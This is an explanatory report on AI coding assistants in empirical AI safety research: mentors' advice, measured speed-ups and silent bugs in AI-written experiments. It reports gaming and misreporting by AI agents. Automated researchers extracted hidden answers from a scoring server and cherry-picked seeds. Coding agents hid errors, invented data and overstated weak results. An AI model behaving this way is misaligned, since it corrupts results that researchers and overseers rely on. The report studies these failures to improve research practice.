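# AI coding assistants in empirical AI safety research

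## What safety researchers were advised to do, and why

AI coding assistants write or edit computer code at a person's request. Some finish the line a programmer is typing, while others take on a whole task, running the code and continuing to work on it until it works. Empirical AI safety researchers run tests on actual AI models to find out, for example, whether a cleverly worded request can get a model to help with a crime, or whether a particular kind of training makes it deceive. Most of the work in such a test is programming, and from early 2025 well-known mentors in the field told new researchers to use coding assistants for it routinely.

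The most detailed advice came from two of these mentors, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, and their collaborators. Perez is a safety researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models. Both supervise newcomers through MATS, a mentoring programme that places new researchers (called scholars, or more recently fellows) with established ones. Boyd Kane (2026), in *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, compares the programme to a broker between independent mentors and mentees. Its main phase lasts twelve weeks. The mentors have full-time jobs elsewhere, so a fellow typically gets one project meeting a week and whatever time the mentor can spare on Slack. MATS budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week for computing in Kane's cohort. Fellows can therefore afford many experiments but have little time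 to run them, which explains much of the advice they get.

### One small experiment, step by step

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its training taught it to refuse. Many-shot jailbreaking, which Perez and colleagues published in 2024, works by filling the start of a prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant goes along with harmful requests. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether this makes a model more likely to comply with a real harmful request at the end. She might proceed like this:

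1. She builds the prompts. She takes 100 harmful questions from a public collection, and a short script places each one behind 0, 4, 16, 64 and then 256 invented conversations. That makes 500 prompts.
2. She runs the model. A second script sends the prompts to the model over the internet, dozens at a time, and saves every reply to a file.
3. She grades the replies. Reading 500 answers takes hours, so a third script hands each one to another language model with instructions to label it as compliance or refusal.
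4. She plots the result. For each prompt length the code divides the number of compliant replies by 100, which gives the attack success rate, and draws the five rates as a curve.

She has found something worth pursuing if the curve climbs from 2% to 40%, and has lost a day at most if it stays flat.

All four steps are done in code. She still has to choose the question, decide what counts as compliance (for example, whether half an answer with a warning attached counts), and read enough of the replies to see whether she agrees with the grader. An experiment on training adds another coding step. Before she asks the model anything, she prepares training examples and fine-tunes the model on them, which means training an existing model a little further. Hughes and Perez, in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (2025), suggest keeping a jailbreak experiment in numbered files that follow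 the order of the steps, with one to run the harmful requests, one to run the grader, and one to calculate the attack success rate.

### From line completion to vibe coding

With line completion, the assistant suggests the rest of a line as the researcher types, and she sees every line as it goes in. With chat editing, she selects a passage, describes a change in ordinary words ("try again if the server times out"), and accepts or rejects the rewritten lines. A coding agent also runs the code it writes. In *Agentic Engineering Patterns*, Willison (2026) treats this as the defining feature because it lets the agent test and correct its work without a person directing every step. His examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A researcher could ask such an agent to do all four steps above and get back a curve.

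Several of these tools allow vibe coding. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in February 2025 for a style of programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". In his post, he described accepting every change without reading it and pasting error messages back in without comment. When a bug persisted, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

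Within weeks people were using "vibe coding" for any programming with AI help. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools almost daily, objected. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, Willison (2025) keeps the term for building software with a language model without reviewing the code. If a person has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain how it works to somebody else, he calls that software development, even if a model wrote the code. Karpathy seems to agree. He wrote in a reply, which Willison (2025) reposted, that he rarely vibe codes fully himself and more often still looks at the code.

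Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, thinks the practice best suits disposable software for a limited audience. Experiment scripts only partly fit that description. One person writes a script, runs it a few times and abandons it, but the number it produced goes onto a slide and then perhaps into a paper, long after anyone last opened the file. Willison's first test for whether to vibe code is how much harm a bug could do, which is hard to judge at the start of a research project because nobody knows which of the twenty scripts will matter.

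### Why mentors want so many experiments

Experiment throughput is the number of informative experiments a researcher completes in a given time. A run that crashes doesn't count, and neither does one that finishes without errors but computes the wrong thing.

*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024) contains the field's best-known statement of how much throughput matters, a list of what strong collaborators do, with rough percentage weights. "Getting ideas to work quickly" gets 70%, of which 45 points are for implementation speed and 25 for the ability to get things to work at all, which includes diagnosing failures and choosing sensible next steps between meetings. Driving the direction of the project gets 20%, and clear communication 5%. Perez describes doing really well on speed as agreeing on an idea with a supervisor one day and reporting whether it worked the next. A weekly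 one-hour meeting should feel too short for all the results. He limits the weights to highly experimental work on language models and explicitly excludes interpretability.

Perez's main reason is that nobody can tell in advance which reasonable-sounding idea will succeed. The one that works may be the fifth on the list or the twentieth, so he thinks running many experiments often matters more than being smart or knowledgeable. He also expects the benefit to compound, since people who run more experiments get better at picking the next one and stay motivated because something is usually working.

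Perez's post does not present the 70% as an argument for coding assistants. It discusses AI models as things to experiment on and gives no advice about using them to write research code. He proposes saving time by making experiments smaller. He advises researchers to start by sending 10 to 100 messages to a model in an ordinary chat window, then to put worked examples in the prompt, then to draw many answers and keep the best, and only after that to fine-tune. Reinforcement learning comes last because it needs the most complicated code. He also suggests cutting the test set to 1,000 items, or even 300, and keeping frequently repeated runs under about 16 hours, so that they can finish overnight and researchers can act on the results in the morning. He estimates that testing ideas by the quickest possible route can yield ten times as much information per unit of time, or more, and researchers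 can get most of that gain without AI-written code.

### The workflow post of January 2025

The connection to coding tools came eleven months later, in January 2025, when Perez and John Hughes published a workflow post. Hughes, an independent researcher who had been a MATS scholar in 2023 and kept working with Perez, wrote most of it. The post starts from Perez's 70% figure and treats knowing the available tools as part of reaching it.

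Much of the post concerns terminals and keyboard shortcuts, and its advice on AI is brief. Hughes and Perez describe code-assisting tools as essential to their projects and recommend Cursor most strongly. Cursor is a code editor derived from Microsoft's VS Code, with language models built in. At the time it offered line completion, rewriting of selected blocks, a chat panel and some agent features. Researchers could also put standing instructions for the assistant in a project file named .cursorrules instead of repeating them in every request. Hughes and Perez thought the $20-a-month plan gave more productivity for the money than anything else they listed.

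The reviewers were less enthusiastic about Devin, an agent that takes a task in a code repository and returns finished changes for approval. It cost $500 a month, and when they tried it, it got stuck on a routine style check because it was using the wrong version of Python. They still thought it was worth watching, and guessed that automated research would probably use similar tools. Their list omits Claude Code because Anthropic had not yet released it, and one commenter asked how to get off the waiting list.

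The advice in the post that has lasted best has little to do with products. Hughes and Perez divide research into two modes. De-risk mode is quick, rough work to find out whether an idea is worth pursuing. The researcher copies and pastes code in a notebook, a document that runs code in small cells and shows each result underneath. Documentation and coding standards can wait, and collaborators discuss what to try next rather than review one another's code. Extended project mode is for ideas that prove worth pursuing. The code moves into structured scripts with tests, version control and automatic checks, and collaborators review the core parts before anyone relies on them, because a single bug can mean re-running days or weeks of experiments. Hughes and Perez report that reviews had caught many bugs in their own projects. Rewriting the notebook code also catches some, because notebooks let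 people run cells out of order and get results that the code as it stands would not reproduce.

Perez estimates that he spends about 75% of his work in de-risk mode. For example, he first tried many-shot jailbreaking in a notebook of roughly 50 lines.

Hughes and Perez don't discuss how closely a researcher should read the assistant's code in either mode. This was perhaps a small gap in January 2025, because someone who spent an afternoon writing 50 lines with line completion and a few chat edits had more or less read them. An agent can produce 1,000 lines in the same time, and in de-risk mode no one reviews the code later. The same advice therefore leaves much more code unread now than it did then.

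They also released two repositories of shared code. The first, safety-tooling, contains code that nearly every project needs, including functions for sending many requests to a model at once, fine-tuning tools, and prompt templates. The second, safety-examples, contains small, complete projects that newcomers can build on. They built both for MATS scholars working with Perez and other Anthropic mentors, explaining that beginners were wasting time rebuilding the same infrastructure and unknowingly making choices that slowed them down. They don't say so, but shared code also helps with AI-written experiments, because an assistant that calls a function other people already use has fewer chances to make mistakes in the infrastructure.

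In the comments, Nanda agreed that programming with AI help was "basically mandatory" and said he had passed the post on to his own mentees. He added that interpretability experiments often take minutes or even seconds, and that almost an entire interpretability project may stay in de-risk mode. He was also enjoying using dictation software with Claude and Cursor, which let him ramble at his laptop about what experiments to run and watch them happen.

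### Nanda's advice of September 2025

By September 2025, half a year after Claude Code's release, Nanda had firmer views on which tool to use when, which he set out in a guide for people entering mechanistic interpretability. He thought anyone who did not have language models at the core of their coding workflow was making a mistake. His default tool was still Cursor. He told readers to attach the documentation for the libraries they were using and to pay for the $20 plan if they could.

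He was wary of Claude Code. He found it tempting but bad for learning and for the rapid back-and-forth of research, partly because Cursor made it easier to read what the AI had written. He would use Claude Code for throwaway work and first drafts. If a draft was full of bugs, he advised researchers to either read the code properly or throw it away and start again.

His advice was different for learning. He said someone picking up a new library should first try to write the code alone and turn to the model when stuck. He was stricter about ARENA, a set of coding tutorials that many newcomers to the field work through. He said people should use a model there only in the browser and only as a tutor, and never copy its code into their solutions, because the exercises are for learning and a finished one has no value in itself.

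Nanda's last recommendation was that researchers who are starting to think about writing up, and whose key experiments were mostly vibe-coded, implement those experiments again by hand to make sure the model hadn't made a silly mistake. This fits well with de-risk mode, because exploratory work can stay fast and sloppy while only the few experiments that a paper depends on need full care. But the rule doesn't catch a bug that makes a good idea look like a failure, because the researcher drops the idea before reaching the write-up.

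As evidence, Nanda also said that his MATS scholars from six months earlier had been strikingly better than those from twelve months earlier, and he attributed a good part of the difference to much better language models. He has mentored around 50 junior researchers, so his impression deserves some weight. But he was comparing different people, and he had gained another half-year of practice at choosing and supervising them.

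### What has dated since

In autumn 2025, many expert programmers shared Nanda's wariness about agents. That October, Karpathy released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for training a small chatbot from scratch. Gizmodo's *Even the inventor of vibe coding says vibe coding can’t cut it* reported that he had written nearly all of it by hand with line completion. He had tried Claude and Codex agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful".

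A few months later, researchers were describing a different way of working. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher whom Willison (2026) quoted in February, used to test a new idea by building something rough himself or asking a student to run something short. Now he gave the question to Claude Code and got a first answer with almost no human effort and a few days of computing. Kane, who was at MATS from January to March 2026, used Claude Code for all his coding, on the $200-a-month plan. He also gave up notebooks, which had been the standard tool for de-risk mode a year earlier, because Claude handled them badly and he saw little point in them if he wasn't going to review the plotting code each time. Instead, he had Claude write a script that produced interactive charts as a web page.

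*Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* (2026) describes a good day as one when the researcher thinks of an experiment, briefs an agent, leaves it to run the whole experiment on a rented machine, and comes back to read a report. The author keeps several of these loops going in parallel and says that reviewing the AI's work takes the most time.

Kane ran into the same limit when he tried supervising four serious experiments at once. All four turned out to have critical logical flaws, because he could not keep them all in his head well enough to check what Claude was doing. He settled on two, with an occasional extra agent for small jobs. At least for these two researchers, writing the code was no longer the slow part of the work.

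That makes Nanda's rule about re-implementation more demanding, since redoing a key experiment by hand adds much more work relative to an original that an agent produced in about an hour than to one that took a week to write. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* (2026) advises checking for major blunders immediately but otherwise verifying a result only when something else comes to depend on it. For a complex experiment, its author asks the agent for a single file that reproduces the main result, then reads the whole file and runs it. This check happens at the same stage as Nanda's but is less independent. Someone re-implementing the experiment from scratch is unlikely to repeat the agent's misunderstanding of the question, whereas the agent may well repeat it in the new file, where the reader would have to spot it.

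Professional programmers have been moving the same way, sometimes uneasily. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) says he finds it disturbing that the two practices, which he had worked hard to separate, have begun to converge in his own work. Three writers describing how the Claude Code team reviews its code, whom Willison (2026) quoted in October, argue that "did a human read the code?" is only a rough substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. On that team, Claude reviews and corrects most changes before any person looks at them, though the writers are describing their own product. Software also has an advantage that experiments lack: somebody usually knows what the program should do, whereas a researcher runs an experiment because she doesn't know what the answer should be.

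Neither mentor's tool advice has kept up with this. Nanda's December 2025 additions to his guide cover research directions and leave the coding section unchanged. The descriptions of Cursor as the one essential tool, Devin as an expensive curiosity and Claude Code as something for rough drafts are judgements about the products of 2025, and a newcomer in late 2026 should read them that way. Kane expects his notes on Claude to go out of date very quickly. The advice to try the quickest version of an experiment first, and to improve the engineering once an idea survives, doesn't depend on any product. Neither does Nanda's demand that someone recheck a vibe-coded result before publishing it, though this has become the easiest part of the advice to skip.

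## How much faster the research goes

The mentors recommended coding assistants from experience, and they mostly report an impression of working faster. That could mean that a piece of code takes less time to write, that a whole project takes less time to finish, or that a researcher gets more valuable work done in a month. These gains can differ a lot. For example, a researcher might write code five times as fast but finish her projects only one and a half times as fast, and spend part of the time she saves on unnecessary charts.

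### From faster code to a faster project

Getting from the coding speed-up to the project speed-up is simple arithmetic:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s + c)

Here f is the share of the project's time spent on coding before the researcher had an assistant, s is how many times faster the coding now goes, and c is the extra time she spends checking the assistant's work, as a share of the project's original time. Without c, this is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when only one part of it is sped up.

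In a hypothetical ten-week project that is half coding (f = 0.5), an assistant that makes the coding five times as fast (s = 5) cuts it from five weeks to one. The other five weeks don't change, so the project takes six weeks, a speed-up of 1.67x. If the researcher adds a week of checking (c = 0.1), the project takes seven weeks and the speed-up falls to 1.43x. Four weeks of checking would cancel the gain. A better assistant can't help much more, because the other five weeks would remain even if it wrote the code instantly, which limits the speed-up to 2x even without checking.

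In a jailbreaking experiment, those other weeks are spent making design decisions, reading replies and waiting for runs to finish. The formula ignores that AI may shorten some of that time too, but it is still useful for checking other people's claims. For example, if AI tripled the speed of someone's research, the work it accelerated must previously have taken up at least two-thirds of their time.

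### Trials with experienced programmers

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has run two randomised trials of how AI affects programming time. In both, open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The first trial had 16 developers and used data from February to June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR 2026). The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, according to Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, a podcast interview with one of the researchers.

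METR measured the slowdown with tools from early 2025, so it may not apply to newer ones. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what the developers felt and what METR measured is harder to dismiss as out of date, because it concerns how well people judge their own speed, and most later figures rely on such judgments.

The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). These estimates correspond to speed-ups of about 1.22x and 1.04x, and both intervals include zero effect.

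METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial tended to miss the cases where AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided listing tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, in case he was randomly assigned to do them without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

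Developers also struggled to say how long a task had taken when they used agents, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concludes that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

Neither trial closely resembles a safety experiment. The developers in the second had a median of ten years' experience and were working on existing projects, whereas a MATS fellow may be writing a few hundred lines of new, disposable code with a library she first used last week. The second trial doesn't support the natural guess that AI would help her more. Its new recruits came from a more varied set of projects, including smaller and newer ones, and their estimated gain was smaller than that of the other developers, though the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily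 be chance.

### Seven people at METR

METR's study of its own technical staff is closer to safety research, because METR tests AI models. In another post from February 2026, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven staff members produced that January. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff member actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x, depending on the person.

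METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. In most of the 34 cases where people also made estimates, the language model estimated a longer time than they did. Staff members who judged their own days also gave lower figures. METR counted only ten-minute windows in which the person typed something, so an hour spent waiting for an agent did not count. The ratio therefore measures saved attention, which can be large even when the result arrives no sooner.

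The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Kane's four parallel experiments at MATS all turned out to have critical flaws, but they might have scored well by this method because the language model tended to count a task as successful unless the user objected.

METR looked at eight finished pieces of work by one staff member and found that about three and a half of them would not have existed without AI. These made up 47% of that person's apparent time savings from AI. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks", meaning tasks that are time-consuming to do by hand and of low value.

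METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code, at a 4x speedup, and four hours in meetings. It puts her overall speedup at 2.5x. The formula above, with f = 0.5 and s = 4, gives only 1.6x. The figures differ because the even split describes her day with AI, while f should be coding's share of the time the same work would take without AI. Her four hours of coding replace sixteen hours of coding by hand, so that share is 80%, and with f = 0.8 the formula also gives 2.5x. The higher figure is right if she would have spent those sixteen hours if she had no AI. If half of them went on Cadillac tasks, the value of her work has risen by much less than 2.5x.

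### Three times the speed, less than that in value

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, and asked separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3x. METR defined value as what the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable, and the median answers to three differently worded questions about it ranged from 1.4x to 2x. To illustrate the difference, METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. The dashboard would have taken far longer without AI, but it isn't very important to the project.

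Perez wanted more experiment throughput, which counts only informative experiments, so the value figure is the more relevant of the two for safety researchers. Even that figure may be too high. METR reached many respondents through its own networks and social media, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR found public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

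METR's own staff, the group closest to safety research, reported the smallest gains in value. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed and adjusted their estimates for it. They may also have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

### One safety project, before and after toy models

On 29 June 2025, interpretability researcher Dan Braun published an estimate for his own project. He was working on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine what it computes) into simple pieces that people can understand. At the time, his team had spent most of its effort on toy models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since used a version of the method on a language model.

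*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* (Braun, 2025) describes the work as a loop. The team trained a toy model many times with different settings (a hyperparameter sweep), studied the resulting figures, thought about what might be going wrong, and then either ran another sweep or changed the training process. They had more than 20 possible loss functions (the quantities training tries to minimize) and other adjustments to test. They didn't test everything in one enormous sweep because it would have taken too long to run and digest, and because they wanted to understand how the settings affected one another as well as find a good combination.

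Braun thought a large fleet of agents could each run this loop a few times, while people read a selection of the results and decided where to look next. He didn't expect the models available at the time to design good loss functions, but he thought a list of their attempts might give a strong researcher an idea. He forecast that 6 to 12 months of better tooling, even without better models, would bring a speed-up of 3–5x over the pace of a year earlier. He thought the most recent month or two might already have brought a speed-up of 1.5–2x.

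By the formula, a speedup of 3–5x is possible only if the accelerated work originally took at least 67–80% of the time. That is believable for a team that spent most of its days running sweeps and looking at plots. Two months later, Braun cut his forecast to 1.5–2x because the team had moved from toy models to real ones. Sweeps that used to finish in under an hour now took more than three, the measurements were less clear, and the team spent more of its time thinking hard about which variant made sense. He stood by 3–5x for the earlier phase but said he had generalised too far from it.

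The estimate fell by half or more when the project entered a new stage, even though the researcher and the agenda stayed the same. Something similar probably applies to de-risk mode. If tools help most there, a newcomer who extrapolates from her first two weeks will expect too much from later months.

One commenter had doubted the original forecast for a different reason. He agreed that researchers waste a ridiculous amount of time on tedious work but didn't think it was easy to automate. His own setup already gave him quick feedback, and if he had time to improve it, he would build better infrastructure and better methods for choosing settings instead of handing the work to agents. He also disputed that a team in Braun's position needed to search settings so exhaustively. If he is right, researchers could have gotten part of the 3–5x speedup by improving their workflow, with or without AI.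 Nobody can now check the forecast as Braun stated it, because the models improved along with the tooling.

### Research with a clear score

Braun expected the largest gains where agents could follow concrete measurements. In 2026, Anthropic tested an extreme case by giving agents a safety problem with a single number to improve.

The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. It stands in for a future when people must supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a method's score is the share of the performance gap it recovers. If the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

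In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem, each with its own workspace and a vague starting direction. They could run experiments, share findings on a forum, exchange code and send predictions to a server that returned the score. They reached 0.97 within five days and 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

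This result is striking, but it cannot be converted into a speed-up factor. The two people spent a week tuning methods that others had invented, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent their own. The 800 hours also exclude the substantial effort people put into building datasets that the agents could not solve by shortcuts.

The agents found shortcuts anyway. On maths problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On coding problems, where the task was to predict whether a program worked, agents ran the programs. Some tried many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score best. Others extracted the hidden answers from the scoring server by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these shortcuts,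 but they detected and disqualified the entries that used them. They report that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

Since the agents could check the test score as often as they liked, their results on other data deserve more weight than the 0.97. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The best human-tuned method scored about half that on coding. The second method they tried scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on coding worse. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, performance improved by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and says most alignment problems are much less neat.

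In a follow-up, Anthropic had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, and scored them on public benchmarks. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. These averages exaggerate the difference, because the agents' best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. The agents' main advantage was that they could test and revise their ideas. The researchers could not, and they had at most eight hours. Anthropic does not regard this as a direct comparison. The agents' methods also worked on held-out tests and on somewhat larger models. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 transcripts.

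Together, the two projects provide good evidence that agents can greatly speed up the search for a better score. Researchers still have to choose a score worth improving and check how the agents improved it. Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the main bottleneck.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR made the most recent large measurement, which covers all of Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x.

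The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores for Anthropic's models. It has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't examine it.

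Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if model progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by more than that. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. The growth of computing power has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps 2–3 times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, it must have done so by the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4–9x. Cotra raises this to around 10x because the easy discoveries run out sooner, and stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report that they have sped up by about 12x, but METR's first trial is a reason not to rely too heavily on the agreement between the two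 figures.

Some of this probably carries over to safety research at Anthropic, where people write similar code and may have access to the same internal models. But the index measures how capable models are, and it could rise twice as fast without researchers learning any faster whether those models deceive people. Capabilities researchers also have the kind of clear score that worked so well for the automated researchers, whereas alignment research, as Anthropic acknowledges, often involves "fuzzier" problems. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have shown whether safety researchers were getting the capacity to run more experiments. Anthropic dropped that check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

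## How AI-written experiments go wrong unnoticed

A silent bug is an error that lets the code run to the end but makes the result wrong. It can waste months of a researcher's work, while a crash usually takes a few minutes to deal with, because the bug produces a believable number and she plans her next experiments around it.

Programmers can usually test ordinary software for silent bugs, but an experiment has no such test, because a new model could plausibly deceive people 12% or 25% of the time. Researchers investigate results that surprise them, so a bug is most likely to survive when it produces the result they hoped for.

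Even the tests that scientists write for their own fields can be wrong. SciCode, a benchmark of research coding problems from 16 subfields, uses such tests. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an expert audit of SciCode found contradictory instructions, reference answers that could not be reproduced, and tolerances so tight that they rejected correct code.

### Old bugs and a new habit

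People made silent bugs long before AI wrote any of their code. In a comment on the workflow post by Hughes and Perez, a reader listed mistakes to avoid in experiments on language models. Four of them are easy to make and hard to see:

- Using the wrong chat template. Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, with markers for where each speaker's turn begins. A model still replies if the code leaves the format out, but it may refuse more or less often than the product people actually use.
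- Taking the first items of an unshuffled evaluation set. In a collection sorted by topic, the first 100 harmful questions might all be about drugs.
- Fine-tuning with a single learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step changes the model. A bad value can make a good method look useless. The commenter would try several around the usual one, such as 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003.
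- Leaving the end-of-sequence token, which marks where a reply stops, out of the training examples. The model may then ramble on after its answer, and the grader may judge the rambling.

Papers published by humans also contain many wrong numbers. A program that rechecked about 250,000 p-values in psychology found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers, as Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues recount in *Beyond fabrication* (2026).

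Coding agents write a lot of code that nobody reads, and they tend to hide errors. In 2025, DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools and recorded hundreds of failures. The agents repeatedly prioritized code that runs over code that is correct, and suppressed errors. In a journal app, one agent used a placeholder instead of the password for an AI service. Every request failed, and the app showed users a prewritten summary beginning "Today was a good day". These were apps, and the tools have improved since, but a research script that hid errors in this way could record a failed measurement as data.

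### A grader that fails 60 times

Suppose a researcher has 200 transcripts of a model answering questions about its own conduct, and a second model grades each one as deceptive or not. The grader fails on 60 of them, perhaps because they are too long for it. The coding agent has written an error handler that returns "not deceptive" whenever something goes wrong, so that the run can finish. A careful programmer would have stopped the run or marked those rows as missing.

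The grader returns labels for 140 of the 200 transcripts, and 35 of those are labeled deceptive. The code divides 35 by 200 and reports a deception rate of 17.5%, but the rate among graded transcripts is 25%. The 25% figure is a good estimate for all 200 only if the grading failures are unrelated to deception. The 60 ungraded transcripts could all be honest or all be deceptive, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 17.5% to 47.5%.

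The bug does more harm in a comparison. Suppose the researcher is testing whether a new kind of training makes the model more honest. Before training, the transcripts were short, the grader handled all 200, and 50 (25%) were deceptive. The training makes the answers longer and changes nothing else, but her chart now shows deception falling from 25% to 17.5%, an apparent reduction of 30%.

### Why running more experiments doesn't fix this

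Perez advises researchers to try many ideas, but the experiments still have to tell the ones that work from the ones that don't. The share of positive results that are true is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × e)

where p is the share of hypotheses that are true, d is the share of true ones that the experiments detect, and e is the share of false ones that pass anyway.

Suppose a team tests 40 hypotheses and 10% of them, or 4, are true. If the experiments detect 80% of the true ones, they find 3.2 on average. If 5% of the 36 false ones also pass, that adds 1.8 false findings, so 64% of the 5 positive results are true. If silent bugs let 15% of the false hypotheses pass instead, the team gets 5.4 false findings, and only 37% of the 8.6 positive results are true.

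The share of discoveries that are true doesn't depend on how many hypotheses a team tests. A team that tests 400 with the same buggy code makes 32 true discoveries instead of 3.2, but it also makes 54 false ones and can't tell them apart. To get back to 64%, it would have to remove two-thirds of the false findings without losing any true ones. The 15% figure is invented, and the calculation understates the harm from bugs in one respect, since it assumes they never hide a true effect.

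### What Goodfire saw in its research agents

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes several months of using agents for interpretability experiments. It distinguishes developer agents, which produce lasting software, from experimenter agents, which should produce a valid and informative conclusion. Goodfire thinks most agents are better at software development because it has more public data and more customers than running experiments does, and most benchmarks test it. A developer agent can also keep working until its tests pass, but an experimenter agent has no comparable signal for when to accept a null result or doubt a result that looks too good to be true.

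Goodfire's main practical advice was to let agents run code in a notebook. A large model can take minutes to load, and an agent working with scripts has to reload it after every trivial error. In a notebook, the agent can fix one cell and continue. Agents working with scripts also tended to leave behind many near-identical files with names like run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py. A notebook keeps an experiment's code, charts and notes together, which makes the experiment easier for a person to review.

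Hughes and Perez, however, call notebooks "notorious for bugs". An agent can run cells out of order, as a person can. The two views are compatible if the agent explores in a notebook, then restarts it and runs every cell from the top before anyone trusts the result.

Goodfire found that its agents were biased towards optimism. They sometimes invented data to get past an obstacle. For example, an agent that could not download a dataset might draw the trend it expected the data to show. They also presented weak results as strong, such as by calling an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases a classifier finds with the share of its flagged cases that are real. If half the cases are positive, a classifier that labels every case positive scores 0.67. The agents also mistook bugs for discoveries, accepting 100% accuracy at face value when it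 obviously came from a mistake.

As a remedy, Goodfire set up critic agents. One kind reviews finished experiments, another monitors the work live and intervenes when it detects a shortcut, and a third is a separate model that the researcher can question about the session while it runs. In one case, GPT-5 read the transcripts of a Claude Code session and found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire doesn't report how often its critics missed errors or raised false alarms, so the example shows only that a second model can help.

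### Do unreviewed experiments cost less than unreviewed software?

Goodfire distinguishes between deep and shallow validation debt. The debt is deep when agents build an application that nobody understands, because people then can't change it without more help from agents, and the problem grows. An unreviewed experiment creates only shallow debt, in Goodfire's view, because researchers can still work on related questions.

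A wrong result does little harm to other work if nobody uses it. If an agent's chart about one jailbreak is wrong, a colleague can still study another. But Goodfire describes launching a batch of parallel follow-ups immediately after a successful first experiment, and these all depend on the first result. With the buggy code in the example above, 63% of the positive results were false, so most such batches would be following up an effect that doesn't exist. A false finding can keep shaping a project without causing any visible failure, whereas a faulty application tends to break when people use it.

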